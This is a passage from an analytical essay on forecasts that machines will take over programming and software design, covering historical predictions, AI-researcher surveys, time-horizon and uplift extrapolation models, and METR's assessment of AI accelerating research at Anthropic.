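If machines did all the technical work, people would still have to say what they wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this takes much of the effort, as anyone who has commissioned software knows. Machines could do a good deal of this work too. At a clinic, for example, they could interview everyone and show them working versions of the software.

Conflicts would remain, such as whether an urgent patient's shorter wait is worth three other patients' longer ones. An agent could propose a compromise, perhaps a better one than the manager would think of, but the people who lose out might accept it only if they had been able to argue their case to someone accountable to them. In one of his slides, Narayanan asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence. If procedures matter, making good decisions isn't enough to give a machine the right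 to make them.

People can also give this power away. Many small clinics already accept whatever rules come with the booking software they buy, because nobody has time to argue about them. A clinic that let an agent set its priorities would go a little further, and could reverse that decision as long as someone there could overrule the program.

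## Forecasts of automated programming, past and present

Forecasts that machines will take over programming are almost as old as programming. In 1954 the IBM team designing FORTRAN, one of the first languages in which people could write formulas instead of machine instructions, expected it to virtually eliminate coding and debugging. FORTRAN removed a lot of tedious work, but programmers used the time they saved to write larger programs, which also had bugs.

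### The record

In a 1960 essay about what companies would be like in 1985, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that the programming occupation was far more likely to die out, as computers became able to program themselves, than to become all-powerful. He also expected machines to be technically capable of every job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. In 1985 there were many more programmers than in 1960, and no machine could do their work.

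James Martin's *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982) argued that the number of computers was growing so much faster than the number of programmers that most computers would have to do useful work without one. Martin expected office workers to build their own programs with simpler tools. He was partly right, since spreadsheets let hundreds of millions of people set up calculations that would once have needed a programmer. But companies also wanted more software of other kinds, and the number of programmers kept rising. Errors also persisted, and researchers found mistakes in most of the business spreadsheets they audited.

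In 1985, David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, gave a reason why such forecasts kept failing. He observed that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people had at the time. FORTRAN was called automatic programming until its use became common, and then it was called programming. Each new language left more of the details to the machine, but a person still had to state exactly what the program should do. Parnas was describing the past, but his description also held for the next 35 years.

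Dijkstra's *The next fifty years*, an essay from the 1990s, covers a fifty-year span, as the forecast for 2076 does. Dijkstra hoped that people would learn to derive programs and proofs by manipulating formulas according to fixed rules, and thought this would keep them busy for at least five decades. He expected little help from the software industry, which he accused of creating complexity for its own sake. About thirty years later, part of this has come early, because machines write formal proofs on a huge scale, though Dijkstra did not foresee that machines would do this work. Few human programmers work this way, and a proof of 43 million lines is nearly the opposite of the simplicity he wanted.

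In 2017, Jay Jay Billings and three colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory predicted that machines would write most of their own code by 2040. That prediction now looks too cautious. AI wrote half of Google's new code in 2025, and the industry as a whole will probably pass that share before 2030.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, erred in the other direction when he predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic roughly met the first deadline by its own count, but the rest of the world did not. Even Google was at 75 per cent in April 2026. Amodei also said that people would still make the overall design decisions, which most retellings left out.

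*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted. They revised this estimate to 75 per cent in the summer.

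Cotra's January 2026 forecast was too cautious, as Cotra realised within two months. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the longest would be just under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be below about 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. In March, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That guess is hard to check because METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons that long.

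### Whether the errors run one way

The best-known forecasts made before 2020 that gave specific dates were nearly all too early. Forecasters' overall record was probably better than this suggests, because people rarely quote those who said in 1960 that there would still be programmers in 1985. Brooks is a famous exception, having correctly doubted in 1986 that any single advance would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

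More recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Forecasts of specific feats have mostly put them too late, while Amodei's forecast of what programmers everywhere would do was too early. If this pattern continued, machines would become able to do the work sooner than experts expect, but people would hand it over later than enthusiasts expect. The pattern rests on few cases, however, and it does not fit *AI 2027*, which predicted even easily measured developments too early.

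The technology has also changed in a way that weakens the lesson of the older failures. A compiler doesn't decide what a program should do, so if a FORTRAN programmer forgot a case, the compiler translated the program without it. A language model fills the gaps in an incomplete request. English could still be called a very high-level language, as Parnas might have called it, but the machine now makes many of the design decisions. The tasks these models can complete have also grown much longer. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model behind the original ChatGPT could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. Models reached 12-hour tasks a little over three years later, after ten and a half doublings.

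Simon's and Martin's failed forecasts are therefore weak evidence about what machines will be able to do by 2076. They are better evidence about employment, because demand for programming grew each time it became easier.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys are less prone to selective memory, because researchers record everybody's answer before the outcome is known. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) replied in May and June 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues extended the survey to six venues in autumn 2023 and got 2,778 replies (15 per cent).

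Both surveys asked when *high-level machine intelligence* would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents got a question about *full automation of labour*, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the instructions for both told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The years in which the average reached 50 per cent were:

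| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates in the two columns should be close. In 2023 they were 69 years apart, with 2076 in between. People could therefore use the same survey to support the forecast, by quoting the first column, or to attack it, by quoting the second.

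Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. People who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of obstacles. They may also have considered adoption despite being told not to. A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. When people were asked for the year in which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, their answers averaged 17 years away, but when they were asked for the chance by a given year, their answers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away.

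The two columns conflict less over software than they seem to. Machines that can do every task can design software, so the chance that they can design software by 2076 must be at least as high as the chance that they can do everything by then. The first column therefore implies better than even odds that software design by machines will be technically feasible by 2076. The second gives a minimum below one half, which is compatible with any higher figure for software alone. How much higher depends on when machines could do programming relative to other work, and many of these researchers put it near the end. "Computer and mathematical" was the most common category for the last jobs that machines would be able to do, with 91 answers.

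In a 2016 survey, AI researchers who had studied in North America gave even odds that AI research would be automated within 124 years, while others who had studied there expected machines to do every task within 74. The first group may have been influenced by how hard their own work feels.

Forecasts of specific milestones are easier to score. In 2016, survey respondents gave AI an even chance of writing clear Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, within about eight years. OpenAI's Codex could do essentially this in 2021. In 2023, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment-processing site from scratch by 2028. By late 2026, agents were building comparable web applications for about $22, although a working site isn't proof that it can handle payments safely. The 2023 respondents also thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing mathematical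 problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem three years later, in September 2026, as *Live Science* reported.

Those forecasting errors are large and all in the same direction. But they concern work that a machine can check, where AI has improved fastest, so they do not show that the researchers were equally wrong about design.

In summer 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks that people were then paid to do. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 90 per cent of them within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50, or by 2068. Answers differed significantly between the conferences, and people at the one devoted to human-level AI expected everything sooner, so forecasts depend on which experts are asked as well as on how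 the questions are worded.

A newer panel, set up by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, surveys several hundred experts repeatedly and will score their forecasts. On average, its members gave a 23 per cent chance that the world of 2030 would mostly resemble a scenario of rapid progress in which, among other things, AI outcompetes any human software engineer. That is a substantial probability for an event 46 years before the end of the fifty-year period.

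### How forecasters turn trends into dates

The AI Futures Project also builds mathematical models. Its main programming milestone is the *automated coder*, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a form of technical feasibility. At that point, AI alone is worth more than people alone, but people might still improve the result.

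The original model got from time horizons to a date roughly like this:

1. Estimate the growth of *effective compute*, which is the computing power that goes into training a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.
2. Work out from METR's measurements how the time horizon rises with effective compute.
3. Choose a horizon long enough for an automated coder, and extend the trend to it.
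4. As AI takes over more coding, let it speed up the search for better methods, so that effective compute grows faster.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different guesses, to get a range of dates.

The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the one before. Suppose that the next doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as its predecessor. Then *n* doublings take

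T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

months. With *T* at 3.6 and 13 doublings to go, a constant pace (*d* = 1) takes 47 months. If each doubling is 10 per cent quicker than the last, it takes 27 months, and if each is 10 per cent slower, 88. In the quicker case the horizon would even become infinite after 36 months, which is the model's way of representing an AI that can handle a task of any length.

Thomas Kwa notes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this one parameter could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. No measurement so far can determine its value precisely. The doubling time had already changed more than once, from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, according to Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

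By summer 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, ending in spring 2028. Uplift is closer to what people want to know than a time horizon is, but estimates of it come partly from surveys of employees, and programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

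Kwa's own model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. It leaves out time horizons and assumes that the automated share of AI research follows an S-shaped curve. Near the middle of Kwa's range of guesses, each sixteenfold increase in effective compute raises the share by one step, from 50 per cent to 73, 88, 95, 98 and then 99. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold, so each step takes a little over a year and all five take about five and a half. The full model also allows for slower growth in computing power after 2029 and for automation to speed up research. Its median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032.

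Kwa's model assumes that the share of research AI automates never reaches 100 per cent, and the work left to people limits the overall speed, as in Amdahl's formula. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and describes the inputs as educated guesses. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated hardly any research then. Still, Kwa found it difficult to get a date after 2036 for AI that surpasses human researchers without assuming that progress stalls or that people deliberately slow it.

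### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these models assume that AI will speed up AI research, and in November 2026 there was evidence that it had begun to. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks investigating this, reviewing internal data from Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

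Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, calculated what such a speed-up would require (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the argument in full). Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose that each used to supply half of a year's progress. If total progress doubles and computing power grows as before, better methods must supply three times as much as they did. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and also computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

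rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power),

and tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra arrived at a very uncertain figure of about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

By Amdahl's formula, people can become ten times as fast only if machines take over at least nine tenths of their work. Such a speed-up at Anthropic would mean that machines already do most of the programming there. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures, in which agents failed more than half of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, its researchers may have reorganised their work around what agents do well, or the speed-up may be smaller than METR's central estimate.

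There are reasons to take the last possibility seriously. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. The main published measure is an index of benchmark scores, which has no natural unit. If a point near the top of the index takes less real improvement than a point lower down, progress will appear to accelerate when it has not. Anthropic made its redactions to avoid helping competitors, but outsiders must decide how far to trust METR's reading of data they cannot see.

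The AI Futures Project trusted it enough to change its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, about four fifths of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, including software design, before 2028.

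They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments, gave a date in 2027. Extending employees' estimates of their own uplift gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the group's older model that matched METR's finding gave February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from the same company over the same few months.

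The older model had also given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised by METR's result and argues that forecasters who were surprised had made an earlier mistake. That may be so, but when a single report finds something that a model rated this unlikely, the report may also be wrong. In summer the group thought that events were moving at three quarters of the pace of *AI 2027*, but by November it calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of that scenario. Since the forecasts moved this far in three months, they could also move back.

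### What could stop the trend

Money is the most obvious limit. If companies spent $500 billion on computing for AI in one year and doubled it every year, in eight years they would be spending $128 trillion, more than the world's present annual output. Cheaper chips can continue the growth for a while after spending levels off, but more slowly. METR and Lorica saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but most dates in these models require a much longer period, and 2076 is further away still.

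Data is another possible limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This matters less for coding than for most subjects, because an agent can produce its own training material by writing programs and running them against tests. It may matter a good deal for design, because there is no automatic test of whether a clinic will still like its booking system next year. Machines would have to learn this from people or from long experience.

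That is the main weakness of these forecasts as evidence about software design. Much of METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica is unsure how far the findings apply to messier work. In 2026, AI was still clearly worse than human researchers at judging research proposals. The AI Futures Project expects AI's research taste to keep improving along its recent trend. If it does, AI would probably also gain the taste needed to design ordinary software. But this trend covers a shorter period than the coding trend, and researchers have fewer ways to check it.

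### Why nobody can extend the trend to 2076

Fifty years is 600 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, that makes about 167 doublings, which would take a horizon of 12 hours to

12 × 2¹⁶⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁵¹ hours.

If everyone now alive had worked nonstop since the Big Bang, they would have put in about 10²⁴ hours. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon in 2076 would still be hundreds of times longer than that. No task is that long, so the trend must end well before 2076. Even over five years, the faster rate gives a horizon about 270 times as long as the slower one.

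Most growth that starts out exponential levels off in an S-shaped curve, such as

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the initial growth rate and *m* the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before *m*, this is almost exactly K·e^(−rm)·e^(rt). Early measurements therefore reveal *r* and the product K·e^(−rm), but not *K* itself. A curve with a low ceiling and an early midpoint fits them as well as one with a ceiling a thousand times higher and a later midpoint. Better measurements of today's models will not solve this until the curve begins to bend.

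The forecast could still come true if the trend ends soon, as long as agents can by then complete long enough tasks. Cotra suggests that most software projects consist of many tasks that each take weeks and are divided among people, rather than a single task that takes years. If that were completely true, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might complete a project of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no view of the whole might take two months. Deciding how to divide a system into parts is software design, so a low limit on task length would weaken the forecast for design more than for error-catching.

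### What fifty years adds

Whether an automated coder arrives in 2028 or 2049 matters a great deal for a forecast about 2031 but hardly at all for one about 2076, since even the later date leaves 27 years for companies to reorganise and for today's managers to retire. Most disputes between forecasters are about this kind of delay.

A long window also allows for more than one attempt. Suppose that language models level off below what design requires, and that each later year there is a 3 per cent chance of an advance that removes the obstacle. The chance of success is then 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14 per cent within five years and 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78 per cent within fifty. This assumes that the obstacle can be removed. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it is permanent, the fifty-year figure falls to about 63 per cent. Twenty years without success would raise the chance that it is permanent from 20 to about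 31 per cent, so a long failure would be a reason to lower the forecast as well as postpone it.

Other things also become harder to predict over longer periods. Someone forecasting 2031 can assume that companies, laws and the uses of software will be roughly the same as today. Over fifty years, governments could ban the most capable systems and later allow them again, or a war could destroy the factories that make advanced chips. Software may also change as much as it has since 1976. A forecaster then would have had to foresee personal computers, the web and smartphones to describe what most programmers work on now.
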